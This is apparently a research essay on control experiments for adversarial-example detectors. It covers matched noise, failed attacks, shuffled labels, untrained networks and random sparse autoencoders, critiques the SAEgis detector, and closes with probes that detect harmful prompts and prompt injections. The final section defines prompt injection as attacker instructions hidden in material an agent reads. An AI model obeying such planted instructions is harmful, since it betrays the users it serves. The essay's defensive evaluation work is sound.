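In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) matched the noise to the type of attack. For FGSM and its iterative versions, they added Gaussian noise with the same average L2 length as the adversarial perturbations. For attacks that push a few pixels to their minimum or maximum, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen pixels. The average FGSM perturbation on CIFAR-10 had an L2 length of 2.74, equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of about 12.6 on a 0–255 colour scale. Their network correctly classified 82.6 percent of clean images, 79.2 percent of noisy ones and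 7 percent of FGSM ones, so the size of the perturbation alone did not explain the attack's effect.

One of their two detection scores was the kernel density in the network's last hidden layer, which should be lower for adversarial images. They compared each adversarial image with its clean original and with a noisy copy of that original. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images for which the adversarial version had the lower density. If the attack affected density the same way noise does, the last column would be near 50 percent.

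| Attack | Lower than the clean original | Lower than the noisy copy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| Iterative FGSM, stopped at the first wrong answer | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Iterative FGSM, continued well past it | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| JSMA, which changes a few pixels | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.4% | 90.4% |

The columns are almost identical, so noise hardly lowers the density, but the attacks do lower it. The rotational symmetry of random weights, described earlier, should bring the last column closer to 50 percent in an untrained, fully connected network, but not necessarily in a convolutional one.

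The density score compares each image with training images of the class that the model predicts. A noisy copy of an image usually keeps its correct class, while a successfully attacked image gets a new one. A picture of a panda that the model classifies as a gibbon will lie far from most gibbons even in random features, so part of the difference in scores between noisy and attacked images may come from the wrong prediction alone. If the experimenter rebuilds the detector on an untrained network but keeps using the attacked model's predictions to choose the comparison class, the control still depends on training.

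Noisy images can also count as negatives when the detector is scored. Feinman and colleagues used both clean and noisy images as negatives, and their detector reached AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.95 for the five attacks on CIFAR-10. Ma and colleagues used noisy images as negatives in training as well as in scoring, so that their readout could learn to ignore noise. In their plot of LID values at the final layer, clean and noisy images overlap, while adversarial ones lie higher.

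Combining the negatives makes the scores harder to interpret. With equal numbers of clean and noisy images, the combined AUROC is the average of two separate ones:

AUROC(combined) = ½ AUROC(against clean) + ½ AUROC(against noisy)

A detector that responds only to the size of the disturbance could have an AUROC of 1 against clean images and 0.5 against noisy ones, which gives a respectable combined AUROC of 0.75. The formula also gives a lower limit for the AUROC against noisy images alone. Ma and colleagues' combined AUROC of 0.99 for the Carlini–Wagner attack means that this AUROC was at least about 0.98. For FGSM, their combined AUROC of 0.82 gives a lower limit of only about 0.65, and Feinman and colleagues' lowest, 0.72, does not rule out chance performance against noisy images. Papers should therefore report the two AUROCs separately.

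Noise matched to the attack in size can still be a poor control. In the earlier model of fine detail, the attack adds ±s/2 in each of 1,000 directions where clean images have variance s². White noise of the same total length spreads evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so only about a third of its energy falls in those directions. The average energy there is 1,250s² for attacked images but only about 1,081s² for noisy ones. A detector that uses no class information can therefore separate the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.99 under the same Gaussian approximation as before.

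If the noise is confined to the same 1,000 directions, the average energies are equal and the AUROC falls to about 0.5. A good control therefore matches the spectrum of the perturbation as well as its size. One such control adds the perturbation computed for one image to a different image, which preserves the perturbation's spatial pattern but breaks its connection to the image it is added to. The experimenter should check how many of these images still fool the model, since some perturbations work on many images.

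**Noise as part of the detector.** In *The Odds are Odd*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) added noise to the image under test and measured how the classifier's class scores changed. For a clean image, the changes tend to have no particular direction. For an adversarial image, noise partly undoes the attack, so the true class's score tends to rise relative to the predicted class's score. On CIFAR-10, the method detected 99 percent of PGD images with a false alarm rate under 1 percent. It relies on noise moving the trained classifier's scores back toward the true class, so it should fail on an untrained network, which would be a useful case to test.

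### Attacks that failed

Failed attacks come from the same procedure as successful ones and can change the input by the same amount, but the model still gives the right answer. If a detector flags failed attacks as often as successful ones, it is probably responding to traces of the procedure and not to the model's mistake. If it flags them much less often, it may be responding partly to the mistake, or to whatever leads to it in the later layers.

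The share of attacks that fail varies widely between networks. Roth and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 8/255. The most accurate network's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 2.6 percent, so about 3 percent of the attacks on correctly classified images failed. The least accurate network's fell from 73.5 to 14.5 percent, a failure rate of about 20 percent. Counting every perturbed image as adversarial therefore mixes successful and failed attacks in proportions that depend on the network.

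Strong attacks may leave too few failures to study. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, 7 percent of FGSM attacks failed, but only 0.57 percent of iterative attacks did. With roughly 8,260 correctly classified test images, this leaves about 580 failed FGSM attacks and 47 failed iterative attacks. Near chance level, an AUROC based on 47 images has a standard error of about 0.04, which is too large to detect small differences. It would be better to choose a perturbation limit at which about half of the attacks succeed, then compare the successful and failed attacks at that limit.

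Images on which an attack fails also tend to be ones the model classified with more confidence, so they differ from the successfully attacked images even before the attack. Comparing each attacked image with its own clean original reduces this problem, as does matching failed and successful attacks by the model's confidence before the attack.

A related test is to run a detector on adversarial images made for another network. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found that LID was ineffective on such images. By contrast, the input-only detector of Moitra and colleagues kept an AUC of 0.96 or 0.97 for PGD at 4/255, whichever networks supplied the training and test attacks. Another network's adversarial images contain similar traces in the pixels, so LID should have worked on them if it responded mainly to those traces.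 Its failure suggests that it depends partly on how the network supplying the features responds to the attack. An untrained control would test this more directly, since the attack was not designed for the untrained network either.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

In the simplest label control, the experimenter swaps the labels "clean" and "adversarial" at random within each pair of original and attacked copy, in both the training and test sets, then refits the readout. (For the random-label networks described earlier, the experimenter instead shuffles the classes used to train the network.) The average AUROC over many shuffles should be close to 0.5, because nothing in the training images predicts the new test labels. A higher average points to a fault, such as test images that are also in the training set.

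Shuffling the labels also shows why training accuracy cannot be used as evidence. A convolutional layer with 64 filters at full resolution produces 65,536 values for each CIFAR-10 image. With only 10,000 training images, a linear readout can usually fit any labels, real or shuffled.

Fully random labels cannot reveal how easily a readout learns an arbitrary rule that carries over to new data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a test for this in research on language models. In the real task, a probe (the field's name for a readout) predicts each word's part of speech from the model's activations. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. A probe can then succeed on new sentences only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. Hewitt and Liang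 define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the first layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was hardly more accurate on the real task but much better at memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

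A control task for an adversarial example detector must use something that recurs in new images, as words recur in new sentences. For instance, the experimenter could create 20 fixed noise patterns the same size as the attack's perturbations, randomly assign ten to each of two labels, and add them to clean images. The readout then has to predict a new image's label from the pattern added to it. High accuracy would show that the readout can learn arbitrary perturbation patterns from the internal features, so its success on a real attack would be less remarkable.

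Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines but reject the control task as one. They point out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while the control task gives it the same tag everywhere. This makes the task so unlike language that a lookup table solves it as well as possible. They also ask why a good probe should be bad at memorising, given that people who know a language have memorised a great deal of it. They argue that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find, because there is no difference between learning the task and extracting the information.

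They instead propose control functions, which simplify the representation, for example by reducing a word's activations in context to the word's identity. The researcher then measures how much information about the property is lost. An input-only baseline can serve as the control function for a detector. If the features determine the image, they also determine its 51 statistics, so the comparison estimates how much the features reveal about the attack beyond those statistics.

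This disagreement affects which readout to use with an untrained control. If two networks both preserve the input, an unlimited readout would do equally well on both. A test of the learned-feature claim therefore needs a simple readout. It should also include the most accurate readout available, to show whether the gap persists.

An experiment also casts doubt on the premise of control tasks, which is that random labels cannot be stored in the representation, so success must be due to the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) repeated a part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2 with its weights randomised. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which learns a prefix that makes the model itself produce the answer.

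| Method | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 | Real task, trained GPT-2 | Real task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48% | 7.66% | 94.28% | 13.14% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 69.58% | 45.71% | 94.01% | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 48.75% | 35.76% | 89.56% | 38.84% |

Accuracy on the control task fell for all three methods, so that accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The best method also differs between the two kinds of control. On trained GPT-2, prompting has the lowest selectivity, 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. But prompting also learns the least from the random network, where its accuracy on the real task is barely above the 12.58 percent from always guessing the most common tag.

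The choice of control task can make this problem worse. Suppose an experimenter randomly labeled image classes, so that pandas and trucks were "positive" and gibbons and ships were "negative". This task would be easy with a trained classifier's features, because they separate the classes, but not with an untrained network's features. The trained network would then seem less selective for reasons unrelated to detecting attacks.

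### Why label controls cannot replace an untrained network

Label controls change the task but not the network, so they cannot show whether training produced the useful features. In the fine-detail example, a quadratic readout reaches an AUROC above 0.999 on any injective linear layer, trained or random. With shuffled labels, it would score about 0.5 on both. The trained layer would therefore easily pass the label control, even though training contributed nothing.

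Control tasks can also reveal a difference that an untrained-network control misses. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that took ELMo's trained word vectors as input, so their control was only partly random. A linear probe scored 96.6 percent on the trained layer and 96.3 percent on the untrained one. Taken alone, these accuracies suggest that training added almost nothing, but selectivity was 31.4 points on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probe relied much less on word identity in the trained layer. They present control tasks as a complement to random representations.

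In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the control task was easier on the untrained network, where accuracy was about 76 percent, compared with 65 percent on the trained one. Li and colleagues found the opposite with GPT-2. One likely reason is that Hewitt and Liang's untrained network still received trained word vectors, which made the words easy to identify, while Li and colleagues randomised the whole model.

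Training can raise or lower accuracy on the control task, so the experimenter should run that task on both the trained and the untrained network. Suppose a detector's AUROC on real attacks is 0.95 with the trained network and 0.85 with untrained ones, while the control task, which uses arbitrary noise patterns, gives 0.90 and 0.70. Training has then raised AUROC by 0.10 on real attacks and by 0.20 on arbitrary patterns. The gain on real attacks would still be evidence that training helped, but only weak evidence that the network had learned anything specific to adversarial perturbations.

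## Controls for detectors that use sparse autoencoder features

A detector built on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses both a trained network and a trained SAE that converts the network's activations into features. If an experimenter randomises only one of them, the other may still provide the signal the detector uses. Two studies of language models found that SAEs do surprisingly well on standard tests when the network or part of the SAE is random. Neither study tested attack detection, and SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, has neither a random-network control nor a random-SAE control.

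### Two models to randomise

An SAE encodes a layer's activations h as latents z, then decodes the latents to reconstruct h:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f sets most latents to zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, it keeps only the k largest. Training adjusts both matrices so that ĥ is close to h. A detector that uses only the latents z doesn't use the decoder, so the decoder affects the detector only through its influence on the encoder during training.

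An SAE with a random encoder is in effect one more wide random layer, followed by a rule that keeps a few of its outputs. Random layers can pass on the trace of an attack, so a random SAE on a trained network may detect attacks well. An SAE trained on a random network's activations may also detect attacks, even though the network learned nothing, because the SAE can learn which patterns are common in the large set of images passed through the network.

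Separating these cases takes four detectors, one for each combination of trained or random network and trained or random SAE. Here is an example with invented AUROC values:

| | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Random network | 0.94 | 0.78 |

An experimenter who compared only the case where both the network and the SAE are trained with the case where neither is would find a gap of 0.18 and might credit the network's training. But training the network adds only 0.02 when the SAE is trained, and training the SAE adds 0.06 when the network is trained. Training either one alone therefore closes most of the gap, which the experimenter could not learn from any single comparison.

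In the random-network row, "trained SAE" means a new SAE trained on that network's activations. An SAE taken from the trained network would fail on these activations because it was not trained on similar data. Since a broken SAE is a poor control, the experimenter should also check each SAE's reconstruction error and count its dead latents (those that never activate).

### Randomly chosen latents

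Many SAE detectors have a third fitted part, the choice of latents. SAEgis, for example, selects 256 of 32,768 latents. The simplest version of a random-latent control, which replaces these with 256 latents chosen at random, is almost uninformative for a TopK SAE.

SAEgis uses a TopK SAE with k = 64, so exactly 64 latents are active at every position in every image, clean or attacked, provided all 64 retained values are positive. A random set of 256 of the 32,768 latents therefore contains an average of 64 × 256/32,768 = 0.5 active latents per position. This average is the same for clean and attacked images because any latent that becomes active under attack displaces another. Counting the active latents in a random set will thus score near chance when averaged over many draws, even if half the dictionary responds to the attack.

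A more informative version uses random latents that change in either direction under attack. The experimenter draws 256 latents at random, uses the training images to separate those that become more active under attack from those that become less active, and subtracts the second group's count from the first's. The experimenter should then apply the same rule to the 256 latents that change most in either direction. If the random set does nearly as well, the signal is spread across the dictionary, and there is little reason to single out particular latents as "attack-relevant". It also helps to match the random latents to the selected ones by how often they activate on clean images, since a latent that almost never activates cannot contribute much.

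### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, filled in the left-hand column of the table for language models, though with a different outcome measure. They used Pythia, a family of models released for research, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the normal model and on four altered versions:

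- a model with every weight matrix redrawn from a Gaussian distribution with the trained matrix's mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token of text;
- Pythia's own saved weights from before the first training step;
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

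The last version destroys the input and serves as a floor. The other three are untrained or partly untrained networks that still receive real text.

The main measure was automated interpretability. A language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short explanation of what they share. It then judges whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fit that explanation. Heap and colleagues summarised these judgements as an AUROC, which here measures how well an explanation predicts a latent's activity, not attack detection. They scored 100 latents from each SAE.

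In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the curve for the random-input control stayed near chance. In the smallest models the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. On reconstruction measures, the trained and random networks were also closer to each other than either was to the random-input control. Networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more than networks with Pythia's initial weights did, probably because they kept the overall size of the trained weights. This is a reason to test detectors on both redrawn and initial weights.

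Latents from trained and random networks did differ in what they responded to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained networks but stayed low in random ones, because most latents in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. One responded to the word "tasks" and another to "small", and such latents are easy to explain. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

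For images, the counterpart of a single-token latent would be a latent that responds to a particular local texture. An attack that adds fine noise changes local texture everywhere, so an SAE on a random vision network could plausibly detect it. A random network should do worse at detecting the class mismatch described earlier, because that mismatch is more abstract.

Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found much more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks do well on language because its concepts are rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork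 need not be rare. By that reasoning, how well a detector works on a random network should depend on whether the attack is visible in the raw input or only after a trained network has processed it.

They also tried to explain why random networks yield good SAEs. Text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or the layers may create one. In a small simulation, they passed data built from sparse features, and separately pure Gaussian noise, through a random two-layer network. SAEs reconstructed the sparse data far more efficiently than the noise when trained on the network's inputs, but the difference was much smaller on its outputs. So random layers can produce activations that an SAE describes well, even when the input has no sparse structure.

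### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three baselines by randomising parts of the SAE while keeping the network trained. The frozen decoder fixes the decoder's directions at random values and trains the encoder. The frozen encoder fixes the encoder's directions and trains only the activation thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder lets the decoder's directions change during training, but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value.

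In the main comparison, on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing picks the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, then tests how well that latent predicts the concept in new text, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing swaps latent values to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks whether other facts about Paris stay the same.

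Each headline figure comes from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The fuller results, here for one type of SAE with about 160 active latents, look less even:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
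| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAEs in every comparison. Across two language models and two types of SAE, with three random seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The baselines' downstream results were close to those of the trained SAEs, but not equal.

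Of these tests, probing is the most similar to attack detection, because SAEgis also selects latents by a difference in averages. The frozen encoder is the baseline most similar to a random SAE in a detector, because the detector uses the encoder's output. In probing with five latents, the frozen encoder scored 0.731 and the trained SAE scored 0.849. Interpretability fell further, with only about 30 percent of the frozen encoder's latents scoring above 0.7. Training the encoder therefore mattered for recognising concepts in text, though it may matter less for detecting an attack that disturbs thousands of latents at once.

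The soft-frozen decoder is a weaker null than its name suggests. It lets a direction move until its cosine with its starting point falls to 0.8, and at that limit the direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with another direction that training prefers. By comparison, the best match among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space would have a cosine of only about 0.09, so these latents have considerable room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this by tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers the largest possible learned component to about 0.31. Probing scores then fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing scores from 0.728 to 0.681, still well above what one would expect if they relied on that freedom.

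One of their baselines failed as a control because it had evidently collapsed. On the language model Llama-3-8B, an SAE with a frozen decoder explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.500 on probing with every seed, yet the comparison with it is counted as a win for the trained SAE. The causal editing test also hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a useless one on that model, since the fully trained SAE scored 0.527 and the collapsed one scored 0.485. The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that does nothing can score around 0.5.

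Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on simulated data whose true features they knew. They mixed 3,200 sparse features into 100 dimensions and trained four types of SAE on the mixtures. When some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features. The TopK type, which SAEgis uses, recovered 43 percent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the features a network uses.

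For images, the paper offers only a visual comparison. It compares sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, with copies that have random weights. At two of the four layers, some trained latents picked out clearer concepts than the random copies' latents did. At the other two, many trained latents were also ambiguous and not always clearly different from the random ones.

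Neither paper appears to have received a direct published reply. In the closest later work, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited the measures in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Chanin reran the measures with new seeds on a fixed SAE, compared them with known features in synthetic data, and checked whether they separate early from late stages of training. Two measures failed several of these checks. A version of sparse probing was the most reliable, but even it separated variants of the same type of SAE poorly. A near-tie between trained and random SAEs may therefore be due as much to an insensitive measure as to a poor SAE. Korznikov and colleagues also present their results as a criticism of the tests, and recommend reading the gap on each measure separately.

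Attack detection avoids some of these problems because the experimenter knows the correct label for each image. The random baselines are also easy to use here, since the experimenter trains them on the same data as the main SAE and scores them on the same images.

### How SAEgis works

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* describes SAEgis in enough detail to show where untrained-network controls would fit. SAEgis uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which divides an image into pieces called image tokens. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at nine places in the model on 500,000 samples before using any attack data.

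To choose latents, they give latent i a score on image x:

scoreᵢ(x) = maxₜ aᵢ,ₜ(x) · log(1 + nᵢ(x))

Here aᵢ,ₜ is the latent's activation at image token t, and nᵢ is the number of tokens where it is active. Because of the logarithm, the score grows slowly as the latent becomes active at more tokens. If a latent peaks at 3 and is active at 20 tokens, its score is 9.1 with natural logarithms. Doubling the peak doubles the score, while doubling the number of tokens raises it only to 11.1. The latent's attack score is its average score over adversarial images minus its average over clean ones, and the detector keeps the 256 latents with the highest attack scores.

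SAEgis counts how many of the 256 latents are active at each token of a new image, regardless of activation strength, and averages the counts over tokens. It flags the image if this average exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the same average on held-out clean images, chosen to aim for a false alarm rate of 2 percent. An ensemble version averages the counts from three SAEs, in the first vision block, the eleventh vision block, and the projection layer that passes visual information to the language model.

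Each of the three data sets provides 800 clean images for choosing latents, 100 for setting the threshold and 100 for testing. Each also provides 100 adversarial images for choosing latents and 100 for testing. NIPS17 and LLaVA contain ordinary pictures, and the third set contains medical images. The threshold is imprecise because a 98th percentile of 100 clean images depends on only the two or three highest counts.

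The three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, are designed to transfer, so an attacker normally computes the perturbation on other models. If the images were made without using Qwen's weights, a high score cannot show that a network is especially good at revealing attacks computed from its own weights. SAEgis is better suited to testing the claim about learned features.

### What the published results suggest

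The paper reports precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, recall is the detection rate, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 66.7 percent, which is a useful baseline for the reported F1 scores.

On NIPS17, the researchers chose latents using SSA-CWA images and tested on M-Attack images. The "dense" detector skips the SAE and compares ordinary activations with the average clean and average adversarial activation.

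| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, projection layer | 100.0 | 4 | 7.6 |
| SAEgis, projection layer | 92.1 | 35 | 50.7 |
| SAEgis, first vision block | 100.0 | 91 | 95.2 |
| Dense, three layers | 99.0 | 100 | 99.5 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 100.0 | 99 | 99.5 |

The best single layer is the one closest to the pixels. The researchers suggest that fine textures and edges change in similar ways under different attacks, while changes in deeper layers differ between attacks. If so, an untrained first block might carry much of the same signal. Training could still help there, since early filters learn the statistics of natural images, but the result gives no reason to think that the detector needs what the model has learned about the content of images.

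The tie between the two ensembles also means that the SAE was unnecessary for this transfer. The argument for using it depends on transfer between data sets, where the SAE ensemble averages an F1 of 94.4 and the dense ensemble 82.2. However, the dense ensemble's average recall was 99.9 percent, higher than SAEgis's 96.2. Its precision was lower because its threshold did not suit the new images. In the transfer from medical images to LLaVA under M-Attack, the dense ensemble flagged about 95 of the 100 clean images. SAEgis flagged about 10, which was still five times its target.

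The F1 figures don't show whether the threshold is bad or the signal is missing. Measuring AUROC or resetting the threshold on clean images from the new data set could test this. When the detectors were moved from NIPS17 to medical images, the dense ensemble's threshold still worked well, and its F1 was slightly higher than SAEgis's for all three attacks.

Tuning may also have favoured SAEgis. The researchers chose its layers and the number 256 from experiments on transfer between NIPS17 and medical images, and they also report results for that transfer. They then gave the dense detector the layers that had worked best for the SAE.

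The SAEgis paper suggests that the SAE learns the patterns of clean images and that attacked images deviate from them. But the SAE's reconstruction error, which was also tested as a detection score, differed negligibly between clean and adversarial images, even though the SAE uses partly different latents for them.

The second finding is that the selected latents overlap substantially between data sets, even between medical and ordinary images. The researchers take this as evidence that the representations transfer. Two sets of 256 latents chosen at random would share only about two, so chance does not explain the overlap. But a random encoder might also produce it. If an attack shifts activations in a similar direction on every data set, the random latents that happen to point in that direction will activate more strongly on all of them.

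### The missing control for SAEgis

The SAEgis experiments include no random network, random SAE or randomly chosen latents. The missing comparison would run as follows:

1. Randomise the vision encoder and the projection layer. The language model can stay as it is, because the three SAEs of the ensemble come before it. Make several networks with standard initial weights and several with Gaussian weights matched to the trained matrices, as Heap and colleagues did.
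2. Train new SAEs on each random network with the original 500,000 samples and settings.
3. Give every network, trained or random, a second set of SAEs with random encoders.
4. For all four combinations, use the original adversarial images and repeat the choice of latents, layers and threshold.
5. Report AUROC and the false alarm rate as well as F1, for each layer and each kind of transfer.

Experimenters can start with the random encoders, because a TopK encoder with random directions needs no training. The inputs should be centred by subtracting the average activation over clean training images. Activations in a layer often share a large common component, and without centring, the latents that point along it would be among the 64 largest at nearly every token and would displace other latents.

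Each pattern of results would have a different meaning for SAEgis:

| Combinations that detect well | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| All four | Neither model has to be trained. The attack leaves a trace in the image that random layers pass on. |
| Trained network with either SAE | The vision-language model's training matters, and a trained SAE is only one way to read its features. |
| Trained SAE with either network | The SAE has learned statistics of images that reach it even through random layers. |
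| All except random network with random SAE | Training either model is enough. |
| Only trained network with trained SAE | The SAE finds features that the model learned, as the paper proposes. |

The answer may vary by layer. A random first block could do well while a random projection layer does badly, and averaging the three layers would hide the difference. Tests within one data set are also poorly suited to revealing a gap, because the SAEgis and dense ensembles already average F1 scores of 97.3 and 98.0 there.

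The random encoders are most interesting to test on transfer between data sets, because they keep SAEgis's counting rule but none of its learned latents. If they also produce few false alarms on new data, SAEgis's advantage over the dense detector comes from the rule. If their thresholds fail as the dense detector's did, training the SAE probably contributed something that carries over between kinds of images.

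A result of "all four" would be good news for someone deploying SAEgis, since a much simpler detector might then do the job.

### SAE features under attack and under noise

The SAEgis test sets also lack matched noise, so even a large gap between trained and random models would not show whether the latents respond specifically to attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) included random noise in a preliminary study of SAE features. The study used a CLIP vision model, existing SAEs with 49,152 latents, and 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.02 of the full range, or about 5/255.

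The first experiment tested whether the SAE preserves the attack. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the model raised accuracy on attacked images from 0 to only 1 or 2 percent at layers 2, 5 and 8, and to 11 percent at layer 11. With noise alone, the model still classified 98 percent of images correctly. The reconstruction therefore contains most of what misleads the model. This check is worth repeating before any SAE detection experiment, including those with random SAEs, where a poor reconstruction may remove the attack along with everything else.

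They then compared the features active on the original image with those active on its attacked copy and on its noisy copy. One measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both images divided by the number active in either. If an original activates 100 features and its attacked copy activates 120, with 80 in common, the similarity is 80/140, or 0.57. They also plotted how many features each kind of image activated and how strongly, at several layers and with both a high and a low threshold for counting a feature as active.

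Stevinson and colleagues present the comparisons only as plots and draw no firm conclusions from them. Of their measures, the number of active features suits a detector best, because it can be computed without a clean copy of the image. For SAEgis, the experimenter would count how many of the 256 selected latents are active on clean, noisy and attacked images, with the noise matched to the attack in size and spectrum.

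The main part of the paper gives a reason to expect a learned signal. Like Gorton and Lewis, Stevinson and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. They trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output, so that the directions for the classes had to overlap. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also moved the scores of unrelated classes, such as horse and ship. With ten classes, the overlaps between the learned directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

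An SAE that picked up such side effects should lose its signal on a random network, which has no learned class directions. It might keep the signal on an independently trained network, because classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained from different random seeds developed similar overlaps. This suggests that the signal, if a detector can find it, depends more on the training data than on the particular model.

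Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s better than those of ordinary ones. They took this as a sign that robust networks have less superposition, and could think of no other change in a network that would lower an SAE's error. But Heap and colleagues found that random networks can give reconstruction scores similar to those of trained networks, and that random layers alone can make activations easier to reconstruct. This weakens Gorton and Lewis's evidence, because it shows that reconstruction error depends on more than the features a network has learned.

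Much of the material for a first test on images already exists. Stevinson and colleagues have adversarial and noisy images for a CLIP model, and Korznikov and colleagues have made random copies of SAEs for a CLIP model of the same design. Counting the active latents on those images with both trained and random SAEs would fill the trained-network row of the table without any new training.

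## Controls for detectors of malicious prompts

Detectors of malicious prompts usually apply a linear probe to a language model's hidden states, the activations it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). In standard tests, word counts or even text length can do nearly as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this for harmful requests in *False Sense of Security*, and Kale and Vishwanath (2026) showed it for prompt injections, instructions that an attacker places in material an AI agent reads, such as an email, in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Neither team ran its detector on an untrained language model, so it is still unknown how much of the signal depends on training.

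Most malicious prompts are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. A harmful request is usually a different text from a harmless one, not a slightly altered copy, so there is no perturbation to match with noise. Experimenters instead need matched harmless text that shares the malicious text's words, phrasing, length or position but not its purpose. Many of these prompts also have no attacked model, because nobody computed them from a particular network's weights. For those prompts, the claim to test is that the probe relies on something the model learned about harm or intent (the learned-feature claim).

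### What a random transformer passes on

Current language models are transformers, which look up each token's embedding and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step takes a weighted average of information from the tokens so far, and a small network then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its result to its input, so the original embedding remains part of the sum.

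With small random weights, attention treats all these tokens almost equally. Suppose a prompt has T tokens, and token v, with embedding eᵥ, makes up a share fᵥ of them. At the last token, the first attention step adds approximately

a = M Σᵥ fᵥ eᵥ

where M is a random matrix. A linear probe with coefficients w turns this into

w·a = Σᵥ fᵥ (w·M eᵥ)

which is a weighted word count. If M is invertible and the embeddings are linearly independent, some w gives each token any weight the experimenter wants. Random embeddings are independent with probability one for up to as many different tokens as the hidden state has dimensions. A probe on a random transformer can therefore do much of what a word-count classifier does.

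A probe can detect a word from its random embedding more easily in short texts. In a hidden state with d dimensions, the word's signal is about √(d/(T − 1)) times the typical interference from the other tokens, where T is the number of tokens in the text. With d = 4,096, this ratio is about 15 for a 20-token prompt but only 1.4 for a 2,000-token conversation.

A random transformer's features also carry information about length and position. Many chat formats start every conversation with the same marker. In a conversation of T tokens, that marker makes up 1/T of the average, so a probe that reads only this marker ranks conversations by length. Markers at the start of each message give some information about how far the conversation has progressed. If the detector reads the prompt's own last token, the features also indicate whether that token was a question mark or a full stop.

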